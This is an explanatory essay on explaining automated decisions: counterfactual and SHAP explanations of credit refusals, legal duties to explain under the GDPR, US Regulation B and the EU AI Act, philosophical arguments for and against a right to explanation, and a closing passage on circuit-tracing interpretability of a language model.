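In words, $x^{*}$ is the most similar imaginary applicant who would have got the loan. The formula leaves open what "similar" means.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. Suppose its formula gives one point for every $1,000 of income and two for every $1,000 in the account, and the pass mark is 78. She has 58 points, so she needs 20 more. The nearest successful applicant then depends on how we measure distance:

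| How we measure the change | Smallest change that gets her the loan |
|---|---|
| Add up the dollars | $10,000 more in the account |
| Straight-line distance in dollars | $4,000 more income and $8,000 more in the account |
| Divide each change by how much that input usually varies ($20,000 for income, $5,000 for the balance), then add | $20,000 more income |

Each row is true of the same formula. If she can't easily get a raise, the advice about her balance is the most useful, but that depends on her circumstances rather than on the formula.

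Inputs also change together. Günther and colleagues imagine that the applicant gets a small raise and saves $5,000 a year, so that she has the $14,000 when she is 34. By then her age and income have also changed. She has assumed that the advice will still hold for someone two years older, and that having more than $14,000 won't count against her. With the simple formula above, she would be right. But many lenders use formulas made of hundreds of decision trees, in which a higher income or balance can occasionally turn an approval into a refusal.

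As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose that the bank should also state the range over which its advice holds. They did this for a decision tree trained on old German loan data. The tree refused an applicant with no savings, and the advice was to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. This would work as long as she didn't also open a checking account. Her housing made no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The explanation takes several sentences, but she can safely act on it.

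Some counterfactual explanations are correct and still absurd. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) gives the example of telling a 21-year-old with three years of credit history that she would have got the loan with fifteen, which would have required her to start borrowing at the age of six. A designer can forbid such changes or require some inputs to change together, but has to decide which changes to forbid and which inputs to link. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no method can satisfy a certain set of reasonable-looking requirements all at once. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, add that for many kinds of model, even approximating the smallest change that would reverse the decision is computationally hard in general.

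There is a larger gap between changing the decision and changing the applicant's prospects. Suppose her sister lends her $10,000 for a week. Her balance passes the mark and the bank approves the loan, but she is no more likely to repay it than before. In terms of a structural causal model, her finances $U$ affect both her balance $B$ and whether she repays, $R$, while the bank's decision depends on $B$:

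$$B = g(U), \qquad R = h(U), \qquad D = f(B).$$

Intervening on the balance $B$ changes the decision $D$ but not repayment $R$. The balance still predicts repayment because both depend on $U$. We can therefore explain the bank's decision perfectly without knowing why she is a poor risk, or whether she is one. If enough applicants borrowed from their sisters, the balance would predict repayment less well and the bank would have to change its formula.

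### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution answers a different question. It divides a model's output among the inputs as scores, usually with some version of the Shapley value. The best-known version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. With $n$ inputs, the share of input $j$ is

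$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is how much the output changes when input $j$ switches from its baseline value to the applicant's. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ switch before $j$. The inputs' shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's.

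For a formula that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, this reduces to the weight times the applicant's distance from the baseline. For any other formula, as in Alice's case, which input ranks first can depend on the baseline.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the leading reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. They simulated credit records in which they knew the true risk of default, trained a model on them and refused the riskiest 20 per cent. They then compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated their records as most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason differed between these two comparisons for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less,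 since the model and the true risk formula agreed on the leading reason for 93 per cent of applicants when the comparison group stayed the same.

One of their simulated applicants had recently paid a bill more than 90 days late and was using 53 per cent of her credit card limit. Her odds of default were roughly six times those of people who had just passed. The table divides this gap, in units of log odds:

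| Inputs | Against a random 50 who just passed | Against the 50 most like her |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card limit, balance and use | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random 50 used their cards as heavily as she did. About half of them had also paid late, but very few by 90 days or more, so late payments explain the difference between her and them. All of the similar 50 had paid late, 40 per cent of them by 90 days or more, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits on average, so her card use explains most of the difference from this group. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the reversal was so large. They had also deliberately built in a rule that a short credit history lowers the risk for people who use their cards heavily, so her long history counts against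 her when she is compared with the random 50.

An analyst must also decide what values to use for the inputs treated as missing at each step. Card use is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of the three would create an applicant who can't exist, and Sudjianto and Burakov always replaced all three together. Another method fills the gaps with values typical of people who share the applicant's known inputs. In the simulation, this gave instalment debt an average share of 0.129 among refused applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed instalment debt from the true risk formula, its share fell only to 0.116, because people with a lot of instalment debt tend to be under financial stress, which also shows up in the rest of their records. This method makes sense for finding out what can be inferred about an applicant from the debt, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted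 to know whether paying off the debt would help.

### Why attributions disagree, and what they cannot answer

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median correlation between the rankings that different methods gave for the same decisions was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the paper warns against reading much into this, because two methods with different baselines compute different quantities and "it would be strange if they agreed." A disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline and explain the same output. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one ranking and doesn't know which quantity it measures.

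Recent studies of credit data find that methods for explaining a model's outputs partly agree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a model's outputs for inputs close to one applicant's. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but the order of these inputs correlated at only 0.43, which could easily be chance. LIME ranked owning a home first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. In *XALIGN* (2026), three methods agreed about inputs such as the length and amount of the loan but disagreed about age. Two gave age weight well beyond the youngest applicants, while the third gave it hardly any. The methods are therefore more reliable for identifying which inputs matter than for identifying the most important one.

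Even if every method agreed, attributions could still mislead people about what would happen if an input changed. People often take a large negative score for the account balance, for example, to mean that saving more would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this inference can fail completely for any method whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats each input separately when the model does. SHAP is one such method. If the model can be moderately complicated, as neural networks can, using these scores to predict whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output is not reliably better than guessing.

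A formula with a single input shows why. Suppose the score depends only on the account balance, the baseline applicant has $14,000 and scores 60, and our applicant has $4,000 and scores 40. The attributions must add up to the difference, so the balance gets −20. It gets −20 whether the score rises steadily from 40 to 60, stays at 40 until the balance reaches $13,000 and then jumps, or falls before it rises. In the second case, saving another $2,000 would not raise the score. The −20 depends only on the scores at the two balances, so it doesn't show how the score changes between them.

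Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply changing the input in question and running the model again to see what changes, which is the test Datta's group used for race. What-if questions about a loan formula can therefore still be answered, but the theorem shows that attributions are the wrong tool for answering them. The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models that could produce a given set of scores, and attributions may be much more reliable for a lender's actual formula. Günther and colleagues report a related result from 2025, that attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, but whether a model is simple enough can't be determined from the scores alone.

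*Explaining Models* (Yang, Yoder and Zentefis, 2025) helps explain why a bank and an applicant can disagree about how good an explanation is. The paper considers someone who has to act on a simplified version of a model too complex to understand. If only the average result over all cases matters, and the payoffs have a fairly simple form, a straight-line approximation is as good as understanding the whole model. If the worst case matters instead, a simplified version is never better than no explanation. A bank with a million customers is close to the first situation. An applicant cares only about her own case, and a simplification that is right on average may be wrong about her.

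Even an exact explanation of the bank's decision might not reveal much about the applicant. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets from finance, medicine and other fields. Four were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Thackshanaramana B then compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models, using only the cases where all five made the same prediction, about two thirds of the total. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the rankings correlated at less than 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

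In the study, copies of one tree model trained on identical data with different random seeds agreed perfectly, probably because the program's default settings produce the same trees whatever the seed. Comparing different kinds of model is more informative. For people in census data on whose incomes the tree model and logistic regression made the same prediction, the explanations for the tree model mostly listed marital status, family relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression mostly listed education, sex and age.

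The explanations can all be correct even though they differ, just as two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons and each report those reasons accurately. If the bank used the tree model, that model's explanation correctly describes how the bank made its decision. But if an applicant is told that her occupation was the reason, it does not follow that occupation makes people like her default, because another formula that is about as accurate might hardly use it.

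### A trillion parameters

Sceptics think real lending models may be far too complex for explanations of this kind. In one thought experiment, a model has terabytes of data about a man called Steve, including his browsing history, his taste in music and video of his every visit to the bank in twenty years. It calculates that the bank should lend him at most $14,200. A truthful explanation would be that about 315 billion of its trillion or so parameters, the numbers it learned in training, played a significant role. Steve might need ten or twenty years of study to follow the full explanation. No single fact about him is crucial, and small changes to a few of them could lead to quite a different figure. On this view, the model is no worse than physics, where it also takes years to learn why the data show that the Higgs boson exists, and most people trust the specialists.

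David Weinberger, who doubted that a heart-attack prediction need have a dominant but-for cause, has argued more generally that simplifying predictive models until people can follow them would defeat the purpose of using them (in an essay quoted in Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*). Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, goes further and says that inexplicability is a property of the world. He argues that when a hugely complex model predicts well, it has sometimes found a truth too complex to explain. He still accepts explanations as tools, which need only be accurate enough for the task at hand.

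The number of parameters is a poor measure of how long an explanation must be. The parameters are the same for every customer, so they can't explain why the bank treats Steve differently from another customer, just as gravity can't explain why one plane crashed and another landed. Under Lipton's rule, the explanation can cite only differences between the two customers. There may still be a great many of these if the model uses twenty years of data on Steve, so the number of inputs gives the sceptic a stronger argument than the number of parameters.

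Whether there is a short answer also depends on the question. A limit of exactly $14,200 could depend slightly on thousands of inputs, so "Why not $14,300?" may have no short answer, like the question about rain when a thousand small factors almost balance. The answer to "Why not $50,000?" could simply be Steve's income, and most of the small influences would make no difference to that answer.

### How few inputs decide

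Researchers can count how many inputs actual refusals depend on. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* by replacing an applicant's values with typical ones until the prediction changed. In their example with three inputs, a model gives a high-risk rating to someone who rents, wants more than $10,000 and has only a high-school education. Replacing one value is not enough to change the rating, but replacing the loan size together with either the housing or the education is. There are two shortest answers, as in Alice's case, but both include the loan size, so it has a better claim than the other inputs to be the main reason.

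The researchers tested four ordinary types of model on a standard set of German credit data with 20 inputs. On average, it took between 1.3 and 1.7 replacements to change a prediction of high risk to one of low risk. Giving a typical low-risk applicant just one of the risky applicant's values nearly always made the model predict high risk. On home-equity credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, it took about four replacements. The calculation usually takes milliseconds, so the hardness that Artelt and colleagues describe need not be a problem in practice when the answers are this short.

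These figures favour the view that a few causes usually decide the outcome, but less strongly than they seem to. Replacing someone's value with a typical one can be an enormous change, such as from no savings to average savings, and may be impossible if the input is age. Sun and colleagues forbade changes to age and sex in a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. For about a third of the people the model rated high risk, no permitted set of replacements changed the prediction. Also, 20 inputs are very few compared with the terabytes in the story about Steve.

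Sudjianto and Burakov's results for the FICO data support the same conclusion. They set their own pass mark, so the refusals are hypothetical. Late payments or card-type debt had the largest share of the attribution for 71 per cent of refused applicants. On average, however, these two groups of inputs together made up only about 58 per cent of the gap between refused applicants and those who had just passed. An explanation that named both would usually include the main reason but leave much of the gap unexplained.

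Cynthia Rudin, one of Sun's co-authors, has long argued that lenders and courts should avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read. She reasons that when outcomes are hard to predict, many different models do about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The German data support this. Logistic regression was right about 73 or 74 per cent of the time, and the more complex models 75 or 76 per cent. Weinberger infers that the world is complex because complex models work, but that inference is weaker, at least for data of this kind, if a simple model works nearly as well. However, because many models are equally good, the reasons for the same prediction can differ from one model to another.

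Simple models are sometimes less accurate. Across Thackshanaramana B's 24 datasets, logistic regression was right 79.2 per cent of the time and the best tree model 82.7 per cent. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, agree with Rudin that adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute for using a model that people can understand. But they argue that an understandable model may be less accurate in some fields, and that it is better to face this trade-off openly.

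A simple model doesn't guarantee a single reason either. Alice's lender uses a very simple rule, and she can see all of it, yet there are two equally good explanations for her refusal. Comparing her case with another can show which one to give. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, distinguishes asking why a program gave one output instead of another from asking why it gave different outputs in two actual cases. If Alice asks why the lender refused her and accepted her friend, who has a good score and a car but no home loan, the answer is the car. If her friend has repaid a home loan and has no car, the answer is the home loan.

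When Alice compares herself with a friend, she knows which friend she means. A bank may instead compare her with a group of applicants she has never met, and its choice of group can change the main reason for the refusal. This happened for about a third of the refusals in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. A lender that may choose the group therefore has some freedom to choose the reason it gives, except where the law restricts it.

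## A refused phone contract: what explanation the law requires

The law limits how a company can explain a refusal, though perhaps less than a refused customer would hope. In an important European Union case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, which rated her as not creditworthy. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 27 February 2025 on what such a company has to explain.

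### "Equal weighting"

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company went to court and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. It had already given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

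In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this was not enough. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligations, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK then went to court to have the ruling enforced, and the Vienna court that heard her case asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

Knowing that factors are weighted equally explains very little, because the weights don't include the applicant's own values or anyone else's to compare them with. Suppose a score adds up three factors that count equally. CK gets 9, 8 and 2 points, while the average successful customer gets 7, 8 and 8. She is four points behind because of the third factor alone, and she needs both sets of points to see this.

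More seriously, the score that Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, yet she was refused the contract because of her actual profile. The Vienna court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was factually wrong. The court's expert thought CK needed her own data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

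### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of how the automated procedure works and of its result. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court said that CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The court reasoned that people can't properly exercise their GDPR right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

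Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court thereby rejected, for legal purposes, the idea that a proper explanation must be complete. It also held that a company can't refuse to explain a calculation on the grounds that it is complex.

A company can't meet the duty in that second ruling by listing a few main reasons if the decision had none. Suppose CK's score had come from a thousand equal factors, like the rain on the farm. The company could still tell her that it had added up a thousand facts about her, and that changing any one of them would not have changed the result, but changing any five of the unfavourable ones would have. That explanation would be short and true, and she could understand it. The judgment therefore rests only on the assumption that someone can describe the procedure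 briefly, not that every refusal has a few main reasons. This assumption is safer for a procedure that a company designed than for the weather.

The court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation. The court did not say which changes to the data the company should consider, or how many.

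Such an explanation could help CK contest the refusal. If she learned that an otherwise identical customer in another district would have passed, she could argue that her address is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. The explanation might not help her get a contract. The expert's examples of her data were her date of birth, address and sex, and moving house to get a 10-euro phone plan would make little sense. The court added that the company must explain any difference between the score it showed her and the actual profile.

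Austrian law denied people access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. CK might therefore never see the formula, but a judge could compare it with the explanation she received.

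The judgment settled how to read the GDPR and left the Vienna court to decide CK's case. Less than two weeks later, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to alert the trade association for financial service providers to the ruling.

### The principal reasons for refusing credit

American law comes closer to assuming that a refusal has a few main reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the principal reasons, at least if she asks. It can't just say that her score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation sets no number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help.

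A principal reason has to be more important than the others, and the commentary describes two acceptable ways of working out which reasons are. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Or it can compare her with the average of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and the points are as follows:

| | Late payments | Card use | Length of credit history | Total |
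|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Average of people who just passed | 35 | 38 | 9 | 82 |
| Average of all applicants | 52 | 34 | 20 | 106 |

She lost more points on card use (18) than on late payments (5) when compared with people who just passed, but more on late payments (22) than on card use (14) when compared with all applicants. The lender can truthfully give either as the first reason. It could also list both, which would be more informative. The rule works reasonably well when there are only a few possible reasons. In the American credit data that Sudjianto and Burakov analysed, late payments or card-type debt usually came first. The rule would work badly for a lender that used thousands of small factors, because the four it named might account for hardly any of the refusal.

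Some lenders now use models so complex that it is hard to tell which factors mattered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, considered such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It took the view that these lenders still owed applicants specific reasons, and so could not lawfully use a model too complex for them to give any.

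The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew the circular and 66 other documents on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau said that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. An American lender with a complex model still has to state its principal reasons, because that duty comes from the act and the regulation, but the bureau no longer relies on its statement that complexity is no excuse. In the EU, a similar statement is part of a binding judgment.

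### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which the European Commission's *Article 86* sets out. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

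"Main elements" could mean the most important causes of the result, in which case Article 86 rests on much the same assumption as the American rule. It could also mean the main parts of the decision, such as the data, the score, the pass mark and what an employee did with them. This second reading requires a much weaker assumption, because every decision has parts, even one that depended on a thousand equal factors. But CK might not learn why she failed from an explanation of those parts.

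The right appears to take effect in August 2026, though it is hard to be sure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the act in July 2026. It moved the rules for high-risk systems that assess credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which keeps its original August 2026 date in the amended list that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces.

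On a literal reading, the right to an explanation already applies, but the rules that classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a refused customer would probably find the right difficult to use before then. Even after that date, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

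Article 86 may also add little in practice, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR often does. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that its added value is limited because the Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions so broadly. Article 86 adds most clearly to the GDPR when an employee considers a score and then makes a real choice, since the GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants Article 86 to give people enough information to challenge such decisions effectively.

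### The case for a right to explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to have such a right. Kate Vredenburgh defends one in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). She begins with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't stay out of trouble by obeying them or show that anyone has misapplied them. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's life around them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes.

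She thinks this supports a right to explanation only if explanations protect people better than the alternatives would and their drawbacks are tolerable. One alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness without an explanation. Her example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised this as possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it, because they can't judge whether such a test is a fair measure without knowing why the employer thinks it is relevant.

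Vredenburgh thinks companies and governments should explain the rule in general terms, the reasons for it and what people can usually do to satisfy it. She doesn't ask for the causal history of each decision, which avoids much of the difficulty with complex systems. In one of her examples, an Australian government program spread people's yearly income evenly over the year to check whether they had received too much in benefits. Suppose a seasonal worker earns 26,000 dollars in half the year and claims benefits in the other half. The program assigns her 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income, and sends her a debt notice. Once she knows the rule, she can see the mistake without learning anything else about how the program handled her file.

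The best reply is that some rules are too complex to state truthfully in general terms. Vredenburgh would let a lender decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with a simpler one, and she wants experts to help people use the explanations free of charge. But she also says that false explanations are useless or harmful. If the simpler model agrees with the complex one for 95 applicants in 100, it gives the other five a false explanation, and they may have the most reason to complain. She accepts part of this objection. She would forbid procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply when a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or concerns something people are entitled to. She would accept a rougher explanation when such a decision distributes other benefits.

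CK might not qualify for Vredenburgh's right, which applies only when the stakes are high and people can't reasonably avoid the institution. One cheap phone contract hardly meets that test, although a bad credit score that counts against her at one company after another might.

### Asking the cloud why it rained

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide what people want from an explanation. She agrees that we can partly explain a decision by naming a factor that made a difference to it. But if a lender says it refused her a mortgage because she had no long-term loan history, she may want to know why that matters. A loan history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might only be a sign of wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. She then wants a reason, in the sense of a person's motive or justification,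 and software has none. Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her.

The farmer, however, asked a forecaster, not a cloud. CK likewise wants an answer from Dun & Bradstreet, where people decided what to predict and which data to use. Taylor anticipates this reply and says that companies usually keep their reasons hidden too. That is often true, but courts can order companies to reveal information, whereas a cloud has no reasons to reveal. If a model learned by itself that people in CK's district miss more payments, the company can still give the reason that it chose to use whatever predicted missed payments, even if CK thinks that is a bad reason.

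Taylor also doubts that anyone can reliably find the factors that made a difference in very complex systems. For credit models this seems too pessimistic, since a lender can change an input and run the model again. Her doubt is more convincing when there are thousands of inputs, or when the company won't let anyone else run the model.

Her alternative is to judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, for example, she thinks that justifies action, whatever happens inside it. This is a better way to detect some kinds of unfairness, because a single decision rarely reveals discrimination. Vredenburgh also mentions a rule of thumb that American regulators use to compare the rates at which an employer hires different groups. If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, the second rate is 70 per cent of the first.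 That is below the regulators' threshold of 80 per cent, so it counts as evidence of discrimination.

But good overall outcomes would not help CK. Suppose a scoring system wrongly refuses one customer in a thousand, equally often in every group. The system would do very well in an audit, but each wrongly refused customer would still have no contract and no way to show that the company had made a mistake. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness or people's control over their own lives, and that she still needs to show that it would.

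### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. They argue that a right to an explanation of either a single decision or a whole system would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want. They also think that its supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar ones in science policy, without a good reason. Similarly, the philosopher Alex London, whom Taylor cites, points out that doctors recommend many treatments because strong evidence shows that they work, even when nobody can explain well how they do.

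Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

The best answer to them is that nobody knows in advance which cases these are. Suppose one refusal in 200 is wrong in a way that only an explanation would reveal. Without an explanation, nobody can distinguish that customer from the other 199, so the company has to be ready to explain any of the 200 refusals. Similarly, most appeals against criminal convictions fail, but that is not a good argument for abolishing appeals.

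This answer is weaker if explanations are expensive, or if a simpler measure would catch the same mistakes. For example, the GDPR separately entitles CK to see her personal data, so she could find a wrong date of birth without any explanation of the score. But a company can have the right data and still use them badly. CK's score contradicted her actual profile, and she could not have learned why from a list of her data.

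### Choosing the convenient explanation

A company can satisfy a duty to explain and still mislead people if it has several true explanations and picks the one that suits it. The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh warn of this danger, which they call explanation hacking. The woman in Günther and colleagues' loan example would have got the loan with either 10,000 dollars more in her account or 20,000 dollars more income. A bank that wants deposits has a motive to mention only the account. Similarly, suppose CK would have got her contract with either a longer payment record or a different address. A scoring company that feared a discrimination complaint would rather mention her payment record.

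In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk argues that whoever selects the counterfactuals gains power over the person who receives them. Existing methods usually produce only a few, and some of the best are designed to produce just one. She imagines a child protection agency whose program tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as arriving on time for appointments, giving up drinking or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and could not tell whether an easier change would have been enough. Pamuk would prefer governments to justify whole systems publicly, by standards that citizens set through politics. Such a justification could expose a system that uses the wrong data or serves the wrong goal, but the parents would not learn from it what had counted against them.

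Checking whether an explanation is true won't reveal this kind of manipulation. Requiring companies to choose their method in advance and use it for everyone would help. A lender that always compares applicants with people who narrowly passed can't switch to another group when the result is embarrassing, though it could still have chosen that method because the answers are usually convenient. A judge with access to the formula can go further and ask an expert to list the other changes that would have reversed the refusal. The ruling on trade secrets makes this possible in CK's case, because Dun & Bradstreet must show the court what it wants to keep from her.

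## Why a language model gave its answer

A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text and produces its replies a word, or part of a word, at a time. A judge who sees Dun & Bradstreet's formula can read the names of its inputs, such as age and address, but the billions of numbers inside a language model have no names. The model's owner can record every number in the calculation behind a reply, change any of them and run the calculation again. However, the full record explains as little as the list of all thousand factors did on the farm. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to turn such records into explanations that people can follow.

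In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence in training. Both would produce the same answer, so the researchers had to look inside the model to find out which had happened.

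### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku processes text in layers. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and between them are layers of neurons, small units that add up their inputs and pass on a result. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. The researchers trained a simpler stand-in to reproduce the output of the neuron layers using 30 million artificial units called features. The training penalised the stand-in for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active at a typical word. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas, and the researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them most.

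The stand-in for Haiku had an average error of 21.7 per cent. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt by adding what is missing as fixed values, called error nodes. They also copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine which words it draws information from. The corrected stand-in gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

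The next step is to draw a graph of the active features, with arrows for their effects on one another. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and affects feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, the strength of the arrow is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose a Texas feature has activity 4 and weight 0.5, and a "capital" feature has activity 3 and weight 1. They contribute 2 and 3 to a feature for saying "Austin", for a total of 5. As with the sum $S$ on the farm, each has an exact share of the total, but this doesn't give it a share in whether the model says "Austin".

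Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows with little influence. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features activate Texas features, and the "capital" features activate features for saying a capital. Together, these two groups activate features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features, so the model used both a two-step path and a shortcut.

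This graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

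The two prompts can be compared in the same way as the farmer's field and his neighbour's. Both activate the "capital" features, which explain why the answer was a capital at all, so the Texas features explain why it was "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Many other active features do something obvious, such as detecting that a prompt is about numbers, and the explanation can leave them out, as an air-crash report leaves out gravity.

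These experiments differ from the but-for test in that the researchers inhibit a feature by pushing its activity below zero, which is a bigger change than removing it. With a shortcut available, simply removing the Texas features might not have changed the answer, which is the same problem the two arsonists posed. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary, since several often work in parallel.

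### How much the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic says that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a person a few hours.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much a graph loses when they shorten it. Their completeness score is roughly the share of the input to a graph's important parts that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or features they have removed. For one prompt about an acronym, they got these results:

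| Items left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

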